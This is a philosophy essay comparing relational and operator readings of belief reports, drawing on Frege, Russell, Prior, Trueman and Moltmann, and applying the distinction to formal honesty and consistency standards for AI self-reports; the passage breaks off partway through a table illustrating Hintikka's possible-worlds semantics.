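# Belief as a relation to propositions or as an operator on sentences, and what AI self-reports require

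## What a belief report says, and two ways to read it

"Mary believes that snow is white" is a belief report, a sentence about what someone believes. Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. It need not involve doubt or reflection: among the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) are the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about how the parts of a belief report fit together, because the sentence divides in two ways:

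> [Mary] believes [that snow is white]

> [Mary] believes that [snow is white]

On the relational reading of "Mary believes that snow is white", the word "that" belongs with "snow is white". "Mary" names a person, "that snow is white" names the thing she believes, and "believes" relates the two, much as "owns" does in "Mary owns the bicycle". On the operator reading, "that" belongs with "believes", and the report contains only one name, "Mary". The phrase "believes that" is followed by a complete sentence, "snow is white", which expresses what Mary believes but doesn't name anything.

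Trueman (2017), in *The Prenective View of Propositional Content*, defends a version of the operator reading but calls the relational reading the Standard View. The name fits because Gottlob Frege held the relational reading, Bertrand Russell held it in 1903, and many philosophers hold it today. The operator reading owes most to the logician Arthur Prior, whose *Objects of Thought* came out posthumously in 1971.

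### Names, sentences and what attaches to them

The words "that snow is white" are a that-clause. On the usual form of the relational reading, a that-clause names a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, taken as an object that is true or false and that people can believe or assert. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" have the same meaning and so express the same proposition, which Mary and a German speaker can both believe even if they have no words in common. Treating propositions as objects that names can stand for is called reifying them. Some belief reports have no that-clause. For example, "Jack believes everything Jill believes", from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, describes Jack's beliefs without stating any of them.

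A predicate is an expression that yields a sentence when names fill its gaps. "Is red" has one gap and "owns" has two. An operator takes a whole sentence and yields another, as "it is not the case that" does with "snow is white". "Believes that" takes a name on the left and a sentence on the right, so it is neither a predicate nor an operator. Trueman calls such hybrids of predicate and connective "prenectives". Filling the left-hand gap with "Mary" yields an ordinary operator, "Mary believes that ...", which logicians often abbreviate to B.

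The truth predicate, "is true", takes a name. In "Goldbach's conjecture is true", the name is "Goldbach's conjecture", which stands for the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *Modes of Truth*, Nicolai and Stern (2021) compare this sentence with "This apple is red", which has the same structure, at least on the surface. "It is not the case that" is an operator, and it needs a sentence after it, such as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". Putting a name there instead gives "It is not the case that Goldbach's conjecture", which is only a fragment. "Snow is white is true" is also ungrammatical, until quotation marks or the word "that" turn "snow is white" into something like a name. A name of a claim is therefore not interchangeable with a sentence that makes the claim.

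"Believes" seems to accept either a name or a that-clause. "Mary believes Goldbach's conjecture" has a name after the verb, which favours the relational reading. So does "That snow is white is what Mary believes", which looks like an identity statement. Trueman can parse such sentences his way but admits that the result is somewhat unnatural. Other verbs count against the relational reading. If a that-clause names a proposition, then "Arthur fears that natural language is messy" and "Arthur fears the proposition that natural language is messy" should be true in the same circumstances. But *Why Fuss About These Quirks of the Vernacular?* points out, following Prior, that the second sentence means Arthur is afraid of a proposition. The same paper also objects to Prior's view that "believes that" is a grammatical unit. If it were, English speakers should not be able to separate the two words,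 but they do in "What Arthur believes is that natural language is messy".

Each side, then, has some grammatical evidence to explain away. But grammar may be the wrong kind of evidence, because the structure that grammarians assign to a sentence can differ from its logical form, the structure that determines how its truth depends on its parts and what follows from it. Stern, in *The Truth on Predicates and Connectives*, gives the example "2+2 is not 4". Logicians treat "not" as an operator on the whole of "2+2 is 4", even though it appears in the middle of the sentence, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them wrong. Stern still holds that anyone who claims "it is true that" is an operator in English must explain how one gets from the grammatical structure to the logical one.

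How much the grammatical evidence matters also depends on what a theory is for. Prior was concerned at least in part with English as people speak it, so awkward English sentences count against him. In *Propositions and Cognitive Relations*, Jones (2019) also puts a sentence after "believes that", but offers this as the right form for a theory of belief. Jones takes no position on ordinary language, so the sentence about what Arthur believes is no objection to that theory.

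Both readings have to explain why swapping two names for the same person can seem to change whether a belief report is true. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are both true or both false. But Lois Lane doesn't know they are the same man, so "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, while "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems to be false. An opaque context is a place in a sentence where swapping two names for the same thing can change the sentence's truth value. Other sentences also contain opaque contexts. "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if the painter's other name, "Barbarelli", replaces "Giorgione", because its truth depends on the name as well as the man. Choosing one reading over the other does not explain opacity. A defender of the relational reading still has to say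 whether the two that-clauses about Superman name one proposition or two, and a defender of the operator reading has to say what, besides the man himself, affects the truth of a sentence that begins "Lois believes that".

### What "something" stands for

The two readings come apart most clearly in a report that leaves the content out, such as "Mary believes something". Logicians analyse sentences of this kind with a variable, a letter that holds a place open, and a quantifier, which says how the place is to be filled: "∃" means "for some" and "∀" means "for every". On the relational reading the open place is that of a name:

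> ∃x (Mary believes x)

There is some object, x, and Mary believes it. On the operator reading the open place is that of a sentence:

> ∃p (Mary believes that p)

The letter x stands where a name would, and p stands where a sentence would. So "x is true" and "it is not the case that p" are well formed, but "it is not the case that x" is not, and "p is true" is as ungrammatical as "snow is white is true". Jones assigns type e to names and type t to sentences, so belief is a relation of type ⟨e, e⟩ on the relational reading and of type ⟨e, t⟩ on the operator reading.

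Both formulas support the inferences people draw. For example, "Simon believes that Sharon is funny" and "Daniel believes that Sharon is funny" together imply that there is something they both believe. Trueman writes this conclusion in each style, as ∃x (Simon believes x and Daniel believes x) and as ∃p (Simon believes that p and Daniel believes that p). The version with x needs only first-order logic, the standard textbook logic, in which every variable takes the place of a name. Trueman counts this as a real attraction of the relational reading.

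The version with p needs a propositional quantifier, which some philosophers reject. W. V. O. Quine held that all legitimate quantification is first-order. He also suggested parsing "believes that Sharon is funny" as a predicate formed from a sentence, which is close to Prior's division, so one can accept something like the operator reading and still reject the quantifier. But without the quantifier, it is hard to say what Simon and Daniel have in common.

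Jones and Trueman accept the propositional quantifier but deny that it quantifies over objects. In English, "something" does not always stand in for a name, though it looks as if it does, which makes their denial sound odd. In "Mary is something that her brother is not: patient", it holds the place of an adjective, and nobody infers that Mary is identical to an object called "patient". A defender of the operator reading can say that "something" in "Mary believes something" holds the place of a sentence in much the same way.

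Nicolai and Stern observe that logicians usually formalise truth as a predicate, which takes names, and belief as an operator, which takes sentences. This works until a single "everything" has to apply to both belief and truth, as in "everything Mary believes is true".

### Logical form, existence and what makes a report correct

People who argue about belief reports tend to treat three separate questions as one: what logical form the reports have, whether propositions exist, and what in a mind or machine makes a report correct.

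*Why Fuss About These Quirks of the Vernacular?* breaks the standard theory into four claims: that-clauses are grammatical units, they are names, they always name the same kind of thing, and that kind of thing is a proposition. Prior denied that they are units. Peter Geach agreed that they are units and names, but argued in print that they name sentences, because he distrusted propositions. In letters to Prior, he tried another view, on which a that-clause names a proposition after "believes" and a state of affairs after "is delighted". Geach's published position shows that one can accept the relational reading without accepting propositions. The chapter *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* likewise sorts relational accounts into two families by what they say a believer is related to, and only one family says it is a proposition.

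The operator reading is compatible with the existence of propositions. Trueman grants, for the sake of argument, that they exist as objects, but denies that "Simon believes that Sharon is funny" refers to one. Jones allows that linguists may need such objects in their theories of meaning to model what people say, even if those objects are not what people believe. But anyone who thinks that-clauses name propositions and some belief reports are true must accept that propositions exist. A philosopher who wants to avoid propositions must reject one of those two claims, and Prior and Geach both rejected the first.

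Representationalists and dispositionalists disagree about what must be true of a believer for a belief report to be correct. Representationalists say the believer must have an internal representation that has the right content and plays the right part in reasoning and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on belief gives the example of an imaginary robot that stores a machine-language sentence that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When asked which elements make up water, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to produce an answer. Dispositionalists say that what matters is the pattern of what the believer does and would do. Their example is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth 3 points, whatever is going on inside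 his head.

Neither answer decides where the brackets go in "The robot believes that water is H2O". Jones shows this with a simple dispositional theory, on which to believe a proposition x is to plan and act as if x is true. Reworded for the operator reading, the theory is that to believe that p is to plan and act as if p. This removes the name variable and the truth predicate but leaves the theory of belief unchanged. Jones expects every existing theory of belief to survive such rewording. He works through only this case, but the representationalist theory seems just as easy to reword: to believe that p is to have a representation which means that p and which plays the right part in reasoning and action.

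The existence of propositions doesn't settle the matter either. A philosopher who is certain that there is a proposition that water is H2O must still explain what about the robot, whether its stored sentence or its behaviour, connects it to that proposition rather than another.

### Why AI self-reports raise the matter

A self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own beliefs, states or conduct. People who want to rely on such statements need standards for them, and two obvious candidates are "It never says what it does not believe" and "It does not contradict itself". Neither mentions any particular content. Like the report about Jack and Jill, they are general claims, and if the second concerns contradictory beliefs, both are about what a system believes. Written out, the standard of honesty takes one of two forms:

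> ∀x (if the system says x, the system believes x)

> ∀p (if the system says that p, the system believes that p)

The standard of consistency can also be read in these two ways. If its variable stands in for a sentence, the system must not, for any p, believe that p and also believe that it is not the case that p. If its variable stands in for a name, we can't put "it is not the case that" in front of it, because that phrase must be followed by a sentence. We have to add the expression "the negation of x" and a further object for it to name.

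Whether AI systems have beliefs is disputed, and a representationalist and a dispositionalist would look for different evidence of them. The question here is what such criteria mean if AI systems do have beliefs.

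## Belief as a relation to a proposition

On the relational reading, "Mary believes that snow is white" has this form:

> B(m, [snow is white])

Here m names Mary, and the square brackets turn a sentence into a name of the proposition it expresses. The belief predicate B takes the two names and relates Mary to the proposition. McKinsey (1999), who argues against this view in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, says it has dominated the subject since Frege proposed it in 1892.

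The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines propositions as the things that attitudes such as belief, doubt, hope and fear can share, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. The definition leaves open what propositions are made of and whether they would exist if nobody had ever thought.

### The case for objects of belief

If Maggie and Tom both believe that Philip is reading, then there is something they both believe, and a proposition is the obvious candidate. People can also have different attitudes to the same content. Tom may believe that all dogs bark while Maggie doubts it and Philip fears it. We also count contents across attitudes, as in "Maggie believes three of the five things Tom asserted and doubts two of them" (Crawford 2014, *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes*). If assertions, beliefs and doubts all have propositions as objects, that sentence is no harder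 to understand than "Maggie bought three of the five bicycles Tom repaired".

We also describe what people believe as true, plausible or surprising. If Hillary believes that all dogs bark, and it is implausible that all dogs bark, then Hillary believes something implausible. This inference seems to need a single thing that Hillary believes and that is implausible.

Names give a further argument. If Mary believes Goldbach's conjecture, it follows that she believes that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If "Goldbach's conjecture" and the that-clause name the same proposition, the inference only replaces one name for it with another.

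Finally, the inference "Maggie believes that Philip is kind, so she believes something" looks just like "Maggie owns the bicycle, so she owns something". Logicians call this step existential generalisation, which goes from a claim about a named thing to the claim that the same holds of something. If "that Philip is kind" is a name, the inference about belief needs no special rule.

### What the inference to "something" supports

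Crawford asks whether inferences of this kind show that beliefs are relations to propositions. He starts with Michael Jubien's proposal that there are no propositions and that belief relates a person to several things at once. According to Jubien, to believe that all dogs bark is to take the property of being a dog to be "subextensive" to the property of barking, which means that whatever has the first property has the second. The believer is related to the two properties and to subextensiveness, none of which is a proposition. "There is something Maggie and Tom both believe" then means that there are some things, in the plural, to which both of them are related by belief.

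Crawford objects that a plurality has no order. Suppose Hillary believes that all dogs bark, while Bill believes only that all barkers are dogs. Both are related to the same properties and to subextensiveness, so "Bill believes everything Hillary does" could be true on the plural reading even though Bill does not believe that all dogs bark. Jubien adds that the two must be related to these things "in a specific way", but Crawford doubts that anyone can write this condition into the formulas and keep them simple.

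Jubien also suggests that what Maggie and Tom share is the property of believing that Philip is reading. This gets the order right, but it combines the believing and its content in a single property. If Tom believes what Maggie doubts, he has a believing-property and she has a doubting-property, so there is no single thing for "what" to refer to. It also makes no sense to call a believing-property true, so we can no longer infer "Hillary believes something true".

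Crawford's own candidate is a type of mental act, the act of predicating something of something. Many people can perform the same type of act, as many couples can dance a waltz. A person can predicate something without believing it. For example, someone who believes that Berlin is the capital of France if Paris is not must predicate being the capital of France of Berlin, but need not believe that Berlin is the capital. The same type of act can therefore be part of belief, doubt or fear, and it can be true or false. Crawford first tries to analyse belief as a feature of a person's performance of such an act. He then drops the performance from the formula, because we can simply say that belief relates a person to the type of act. The result is "Hillary believes p", where p is a name, which is the formula that defenders of propositions use.

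Crawford says these act-types are propositions if "proposition" means whatever people believe and call true or false, but not if it means something that would exist even without minds. He complains that some philosophers, including Stephen Schiffer, argue for propositions in the first sense and then assume, without argument, propositions in the second. I think the complaint is fair, because nothing in the inference about Maggie and Tom shows what would exist if nobody had ever thought.

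The modest view has a drawback, though. Crawford takes up a question from a 2003 book by Wayne Davis, whether the thought that two plus two is four was already true a billion years ago. He answers that it was not. Two plus two was four, but truth belongs to representations, and there were none then. He is also inclined to deny that there are act-types that nobody ever performs. On that view, "there are truths that nobody will ever think of" is false, and some philosophers will prefer mind-independent propositions to that result. But they then need this further argument, because the inference to "something" does not show that propositions are mind-independent. As the case of Simon and Daniel showed, the inference does not count against the operator reading either.

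### How finely propositions divide beliefs

Anyone who says that two people believe the same proposition needs to explain when propositions are the same. The explanation depends on which of the main candidates for the objects of belief one accepts.

On one view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The proposition that snow is white is the set of worlds in which snow is white, and two beliefs are the same if they are true in exactly the same worlds. This explains why "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same belief, but it works badly for mathematics. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they all correspond to the same set. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then on this view everyone who believes that two plus two is four already believes the conjecture.

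Structured propositions avoid this because they have parts. The proposition that Mary likes Bill might be the sequence ⟨LIKE, Mary, Bill⟩, which contains a relation and two people in a certain order. Two beliefs are the same if their propositions have the same parts in the same arrangement. Believing that two plus two is four is now different from believing Goldbach's conjecture, since the two propositions have different parts. But if the parts are the people themselves, the belief that Superman is strong is the same as the belief that Clark Kent is strong, and Lois Lane seems to have the first without the second.

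It is also hard to explain how a sequence could be true or false. Moltmann (2013), in *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects*, points out that nothing in a list of a relation and two people makes it true or false. The choice of list is also arbitrary, since ⟨HAPPY, John⟩ and ⟨John, HAPPY⟩ would do equally well for the proposition that John is happy. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Jeffrey King's *The Nature and Structure of Content*, King's primary question is what holds the parts of a proposition together. According to Crawford, King answers that propositions are facts that conscious creatures bring into existence, and that they represent things because of what those creatures do.

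Frege's propositions, which he called thoughts, contain ways of presenting things instead of the things themselves. Two beliefs are the same only if they present the same things in the same ways. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" present one man in two ways, so Lois can believe a thought about Superman without believing the corresponding thought about Clark Kent. This account has trouble with beliefs that many people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics". His mother, his students and his rivals probably think of him in different ways, so there may be no single thought that they all believe, yet the report can be true. A Fregean can reply that their ways of thinking only have to be similar enough, but it is hard to say how similar, and in what respect.

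Sentences are the remaining candidate, and they attract philosophers who distrust propositions. On the simplest version, to share a belief is to have a belief with the same sentence as its object. But then Mary and a German speaker who knows no English seem to share no beliefs. The same problem arises in translation. If "Mary believes that snow is white" means that Mary stands in a certain relation to the English sentence "snow is white", a faithful German translation should still mention that English sentence, and a reader who knows only German would not learn from it what Mary believes. Small children are a further difficulty, since they seem to believe things before they have any language.

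Those who think belief is a relation to sentences therefore usually complicate the relation. In Donald Davidson's version, a report is true when the believer's state and the reporter's sentence "samesay", so Mary's state can samesay with an English sentence she has never heard. This lets speakers of different languages share beliefs, but only by relying on sameness of content, which the sentences were meant to explain.

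### That-clauses with variables inside them

In *Propositions* (1998), George Bealer blames several of these problems on attempts to reduce propositions to sets or functions. His own logic treats propositions as basic. As Protin (2022) explains in *Bealer's Intensional Logic*, it adds the square brackets to ordinary first-order logic, so that [A] is a singular term for the proposition that A.

So far, [A] could be a plain label like "Goldbach's conjecture". The sentence "x believes that he believes something" shows why it has to be more than that. In Bealer's notation it becomes:

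> B(x, [∃y B(x, y)])

The quantifier ∃y inside the brackets governs the y there, but nothing inside the brackets governs x. That x is the same x that stands for the believer, and a quantifier placed in front of the whole formula governs both occurrences. What the bracketed term names therefore depends on the value of x, as with "the mother of x". When x is Mary, the term names the proposition that Mary believes something. The quotation "x is tall", by contrast, names the same string of characters, including the letter x, whoever we are talking about.

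Because x remains open to quantifiers outside the brackets, we can generalise on its inner occurrence alone:

> ∃v B(x, [∃y B(v, y)])

This means that there is someone whom x believes to believe something, and it follows from the original sentence. If we had replaced the whole that-clause with a single letter, we could not have drawn this inference, because there would be no inner x to generalise on. However, the formula does not capture whether x thinks "I believe something". A man who mistakes his reflection for a stranger and believes that the stranger believes something also satisfies it, though he may not have that thought.

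Bealer offers two accounts of when propositions are the same, each with its own axioms. In the system T1, necessarily equivalent propositions are the same. In T2, they can differ, because every proposition has a unique non-circular definition. Protin illustrates this with triangles and trilaterals (figures with three sides). Necessarily, all and only triangles are trilaterals. If someone wonders whether there are trilaterals that are not triangles, T1 lets us infer that this person wonders whether there are triangles that are not triangles. T2 does not, which makes it the better system for belief. Protin admits, however, that some puzzles about swapping words need finer distinctions than T2 makes. He also reports that both systems are complete, meaning that every valid inference in them has a proof, but adds that some unproven steps in Bealer's completeness proofs are far from trivial.

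### Fearing that the proof fails

Prior's objection about Arthur, who fears that natural language is messy but does not fear a proposition, applies to all these objects. Suppose Mary fears that the proof fails. If we replace "that the proof fails" with "the proposition that the proof fails", we describe her as afraid of a proposition, but she is afraid of a gap in the proof.

Prior made the same point against treating attitudes as relations to sentences. He imagined Robinson Crusoe finding "The cat is on the mat" written in the sand instead of a footprint. Crusoe might tremble at the sentence without fearing that the cat is on the mat, and he might not even know what the sentence means.

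Moltmann distinguishes two kinds of failure. The swap can produce nonsense, as in "John hopes the proposition that Mary will win", or it can change the meaning. "John expects that Mary will win" is about Mary, while "John expects the proposition that Mary will win" suggests that John is waiting for a proposition to arrive. Only a few verbs allow the swap, roughly "believe", "prove", "infer", "accept", "assume", "establish" and "assert".

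Since "believe" is on the list, a defender of the relational reading could say that belief is a relation to a proposition and fear is not. But this would give up one of the best arguments for propositions. If Tom believes what Maggie fears, a theory that gives only the belief a proposition no longer explains what his belief and her fear have in common.

King replies that the verbs are ambiguous, so that "fears" means one thing before a that-clause and another before a noun phrase. Moltmann objects that this describes the pattern without explaining it, and that it gets the pattern wrong, because "something" behaves grammatically like a noun phrase, yet "John expects something" can still report an expectation that Mary will win. In *Hopes, Fears, and Other Grammatical Scarecrows*, Nebel conjectures instead that "the proposition that Fido barks" does not name a proposition in sentences of this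 kind, so it and "that Fido barks" are not two names for one thing. This view still treats the that-clause as a name of a proposition, but it has to deny that a phrase beginning "the proposition" always names one.

Alternatively, different verbs may take different kinds of objects, so that we remember facts and fear possibilities. "John fears the possibility that it might be raining" is tolerable English, but "hope" and "think" can be followed by neither "the fact that" nor "the possibility that". Moltmann adds that, on this view, a that-clause would no longer name anything by itself, because whether it stood for a fact, a possibility or a proposition would depend on the verb before it.

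The usual reply distinguishes the object of an attitude from its content. Dogs are the objects of some people's fears. When Mary fears that the proof fails, the proposition that the proof fails is the content of her fear, not its object, so she can have this fear without being afraid of the proposition.

Felappi, in *Objects of thought*, argues that this reply only relabels the problem, because it doesn't explain what it is for a fear to have a proposition as its content. Graeme Forbes takes the relation to be primitive, which means that we cannot define it in other terms. Felappi answers that we would then never know when a report of fear is true, since its truth depends on a relation we cannot explain. If the relation can be defined, someone has to define it, and she finds only one faint attempt, by Alex Grzankowski, who supposes that a person who fears something stands in a relation to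 a sentence in the head. That leaves open what gives the sentence its meaning, and what makes Mary's relation to it a fear rather than a belief. Felappi notes that critics had pressed Davidson in the same way about samesaying, so propositions have no advantage over sentences here.

Felappi's argument against a primitive relation seems too quick. People often know when a relation holds without being able to define it, and set theorists successfully use an undefined notion of membership. She cites puzzles such as Frege's question whether someone who believes that Hesperus is Hesperus also believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, when both are names for Venus. These puzzles show that some reports are hard to judge, but they don't show that we can never judge any. Her demand for a better account is more persuasive, but it doesn't apply only to the relational reading. A theory that puts no object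 after "fears" must also say what makes Mary's state a fear that the proof fails.

### Moltmann's alternative

Moltmann concludes that that-clauses do not name anything. She revives an idea of Russell's from the 1910s, after he had given up the relational reading. Russell held that when John thinks that Mary likes Bill, there is no proposition for him to be related to. His thinking relates him directly to Mary, to Bill and to the relation of liking. Moltmann writes this as:

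> THINK(John; LIKE, Mary, Bill)

The semicolon separates the thinker from what he thinks about. Russell needed a different belief relation for each number of items, which makes it hard to analyze "John believes everything Mary believes", since Mary's beliefs may involve different numbers of things. Moltmann uses a single relation whose second place can take any number of items. She reserves one position within that place for the property or relation that John applies, and the others for the things he applies it to. This also answers Wittgenstein's objection that nothing in Russell's theory fixed the order of the items or ruled out a belief made up only of people.

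The theory easily explains Prior's examples. John's expectation that Mary will win is met if Mary has the property of winning, whereas his expectation of a proposition is met if a proposition turns up. The that-clause supplies Mary and winning, while "the proposition that Mary will win" supplies a single object, so there is no reason to expect the two phrases to be interchangeable. Complex sentences are harder to explain. Someone who believes that Mary or Bill will win need not believe either that Mary will win or that Bill will. Moltmann sketches two ways to block the inference from the disjunctive belief to either of the simpler ones, but does not develop a full theory.

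She still has to explain "John thinks something". She says that "something" ranges over attitudinal objects, such as John's thought that it will rain or Mary's claim that Bill is a spy. Like propositions, these can be true or false. Unlike propositions, they depend on a particular person and attitude, and they can cause things and sometimes be heard. "John said something that made Mary very upset" fits this view well, because John's claim upset Mary, not an abstract proposition. When John and Mary both think that it will rain, their thoughts are two instances of the same kind of attitudinal object, "the thought that it will rain".

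The proposal is weakest in explaining how different attitudes can share a content. A thought and a hope are different kinds of attitudinal object, so Moltmann expects "John wants what Mary believes, namely that Sue will study harder" to sound wrong. She reports that some speakers find such sentences odd, but concedes that this evidence is less secure and that others accept all of them. "John finally said what Mary has always believed", however, sounds natural. To allow for it, she introduces a more general kind that saying and believing have in common, the mere entertaining of a content, which she describes as a reconstruction of the notion of a proposition. So when one person says what another believes, they share something very like a proposition, even though no that-clause names it.

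## Belief as an operator on a sentence

As Sayward (2006) explains in *What Is the Logic of Propositional Identity?*, Arthur Prior builds "John believes that snow is white" by putting "John believes that" directly in front of the sentence "snow is white". Defenders of the relational reading add a step by first turning "snow is white" into a name.

Prior bases this on a principle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* that only a sentence can convey what a sentence says. "That snow is white" is not a sentence, so it can't name what "Snow is white" says. The sentence can't name what it says either, because then the phrase "the object named by 'Snow is white'" would name the same thing, and that phrase isn't a sentence. The argument depends entirely on Wittgenstein's principle. Believers in propositions will reject the principle because they think we can refer to what a sentence says without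 saying it, much as we can refer to a song without singing it.

Prior treats "the proposition that" in the same way. In "The proposition that p is the same as the proposition that q", he treats everything except p and q as one long connective, like "if and only if". He can therefore say that two people share a belief, or that two beliefs differ, without treating beliefs as relations to objects. He writes this connective as "=" and gives it the two standard axioms for identity between objects. A = A always holds, and if A = B, then replacing B with A in a longer sentence doesn't change what the longer sentence means. So if the proposition that p is the proposition that q, then James believes that p if and only if he believes that q. Prior denies that necessary equivalence is enough for sameness, and compares that view to saying that two people are identical because they have the same barber.

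This leaves open when two sentences do say the same thing. Sayward thinks Prior needs more axioms. He proposes that joining a sentence to itself with "and" doesn't change what is said, and that regrouping sentences joined by "and" doesn't either. He rejects a cancellation rule, which holds that if two sentences say the same thing and differ only in that one contains A where the other contains B, then A and B say the same thing. Given his axioms, "(p and q) and r" says the same as "(p and q) and (q and r)". The cancellation rule would then imply that r says the same as "q and r", which is absurd. A defender of the operator reading thus has to decide how finely to distinguish beliefs, just as a defender of propositions does.

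### Trueman's case against the relational reading

Trueman calls his version of Prior's analysis the Prenective View. On this view, we use the sentence "Sharon is funny" to give the content of Simon's belief rather than to name it. He addresses his argument to people who already accept propositions, and he starts with a question about those propositions.

Propositions are true or false, so they must have contents. The proposition that Sharon is funny, for example, has the content that Sharon is funny. If having a content always consists in standing in a relation to a proposition, then this proposition has its content by standing in a relation to itself. Trueman finds that absurd, since a relation to itself wouldn't make the proposition about Sharon. If the proposition also stood in some relation to Sharon, its relation to itself would still explain nothing, because the relation to Sharon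 would already explain the content.

The defender of propositions therefore needs a different account of how propositions get their contents. One option is to appeal to truth conditions:

> Necessarily, the proposition that Sharon is funny is true if and only if Sharon is funny.

Trueman points out that "necessarily, x is true if and only if p" is a prenective, meaning that it takes a name on the left and a sentence on the right, as "x believes that p" does. He asks why, if a prenective can give the content of a proposition, we shouldn't use one to give the content of a belief. We would then not need a proposition to give the belief's content.

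Jones makes a similar point with a cat called Tibbles. Suppose that believing that Tibbles is hungry is standing in a certain relation to a proposition called Tom. We then have to explain what Tom has to do with whether Tibbles is hungry, and for that we need an expression that connects the name "Tom" with the sentence "Tibbles is hungry". Without one, Jones says, a "veil of propositions" separates believers from the world their beliefs are about.

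The other option is that a structured proposition gets its content from its parts, here Sharon and the property of being funny. Many philosophers find this attractive, but Trueman thinks it is open to an objection that Wittgenstein raised against Bertrand Russell.

### Judging that Desdemona Iagos Cassio

In 1903, when Russell still held the relational reading, he thought that the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio contained Desdemona, Cassio and love, and that what held it together was that love actually related Desdemona to Cassio. But in Shakespeare's play Desdemona doesn't love Cassio, so on this theory there is no such proposition, and Othello can't make his mistake. In 1910 Russell replaced the proposition with a list of the things the judgment is about:

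> Judges(Othello, Desdemona, Cassio, love)

This is the multiple-relation theory, which Moltmann later adapted. All the items on the list exist whether or not Desdemona loves Cassio, so Othello can now be wrong. Wittgenstein objected that a correct theory must show that it is impossible to judge nonsense, and Russell's does not. Love is just another item on the list, so nothing prevents us from replacing it with a person:

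> Judges(Othello, Desdemona, Cassio, Iago)

According to this formula, Othello judges that Desdemona Iagos Cassio, which is nonsense. In 1913 Russell added the logical form of the judgment as a further item, but we could replace that with Iago too.

Russell could have answered with a rule that the last item must be a relation. Trueman argues that this works only if the rule is about words. A rule about things would be that if someone judges a, b and R in this way, then R is a relation. That rule would make the formula with Iago false, but a false sentence still means something, and Trueman thinks the formula must be as meaningless as "Othello judges that Desdemona Iagos Cassio".

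His reason is that when we report what people judge, we try to see how the world seems to them, so it must be possible to tell from a report what they judge. We can't tell what either person judges from a less direct report, such as "Daniel judges everything that Simon judges". But Trueman holds that if we can report a judgment at all, we can report it directly. A direct report of the judgment about Iago would be nonsense, so he concludes that there can be no report of it, true or false.

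If the rule is about words, it allows only a two-place predicate in the last position. "Iago" is a name, so the formula is now ungrammatical, which is the result Trueman wants. But the word for love must then be a predicate, and a predicate has gaps that we must fill to get a complete sentence. The only sensible way to fill them is with "Desdemona" and "Cassio":

> Judges(Othello, Desdemona loves Cassio)

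The formula now has a name on the left and a sentence on the right, as in Prior's analysis. Trueman thinks Russell would have seen it as a return to his 1903 theory, because he would have read "Desdemona loves Cassio" as standing for a complex object, whereas on the Prenective View it is just a sentence.

Trueman then applies the same reasoning to propositions. If a proposition gets its content from its parts, we have to exclude a proposition built from Sharon and Daniel, whose content would be that Sharon Daniels. Again we have to make the description of this proposition ungrammatical, not just deny that the proposition exists, so we must replace "Sharon" and "funniness" with the sentence "Sharon is funny". The account then uses a prenective, as the account in terms of truth conditions did. Some theories can't make this change. For example, if propositions are sequences, ⟨Sharon, Daniel⟩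 is a sequence too, and it makes sense to talk about it. Trueman doesn't claim to have considered every theory of propositions. He thinks that once we accept a prenective for propositions, it would be unnatural not to accept one for beliefs.

### How a defender of propositions can reply

A defender of propositions can accept the prenective for propositions and still deny that "believes" works the same way. If a contract states that the rent is due on Friday and Mary signs it, she is committed to paying on Friday. We need a sentence to give the contract's content, but "signs" still relates Mary to an object. Belief could likewise relate Mary to a proposition, even though we need a sentence to give the proposition's content.

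Trueman would say that the contract exists anyway, whereas the proposition is there only to pass on its content. That is true only if propositions are not needed for anything else, and he says he is not trying to show this. If we already need them as what names like "Goldbach's conjecture" stand for, for example, using them for belief as well adds little to what we already accept. This seems the best reply, because it accepts Trueman's point about propositions and rejects only the extension to belief.

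One can also deny that the formula with Iago has to be nonsense. Jones (2023), in *Properties and Propositions*, a review of Trueman's 2021 book of the same name, points out that strict rules about which expressions combine are optional. In cumulative type theory, a more flexible system, a position that accepts predicates also accepts names. The formula with Daniel in the place of funniness would then be meaningful, even though "Sharon Daniels" would still be nonsense. Jones is discussing a different argument of Trueman's, but the point also helps the defender of propositions here. The formula with Daniel would falsely describe how some proposition is built, but it would not credit any proposition with a nonsensical content.

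That reply still doesn't explain why Sharon and funniness make up something true or false, while Sharon and Daniel do not. Stephen Schiffer endorses the suggestion that there is little to explain. It is trivial that an object has the property of being white if and only if it is white, and it seems just as trivial that the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. In *Reply to Schiffer and Caplan* (2023), Scott Soames grants that the two claims are almost equally trivial, but he thinks it is easy to say what properties must be like for objects to have them and harder to say what propositions must be like to be true or false.

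The Prenective View is hard to state. "Contents are not objects" seems to refer to contents and deny something of them, which the view rules out. Trueman answers that we have to rewrite such sentences until only whole sentences express contents, and dismiss as nonsense whatever we can't rewrite. He admits that parts of his own paper may be nonsense of a helpful kind. Speaks (2023), in *Higher-orderism*, makes a similar objection to Jones, who explains his view by saying that propositions are not objects but "entities of type t". Speaks argues that if this way of talking makes sense, others can use it too, and can still ask what propositions are and whether they represent anything.

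### Hintikka's semantics

Prior and Trueman explain the structure of a belief report, but not when it is true. In 1962 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed an answer using possible worlds. Let B stand for "Mary believes that". Then B(snow is white) is true at a world if and only if snow is white at every world compatible with what Mary believes there.

Suppose there are just three worlds. Mary is sure that snow is white but has no idea whether it is raining, and her beliefs are the same at each world:

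| World | Is snow white? | Is it raining? | Worlds compatible with Mary's beliefs | B(snow is white) | B(it is raining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 | true | false |
| w2 | yes | no | w1, w2 | true | false |
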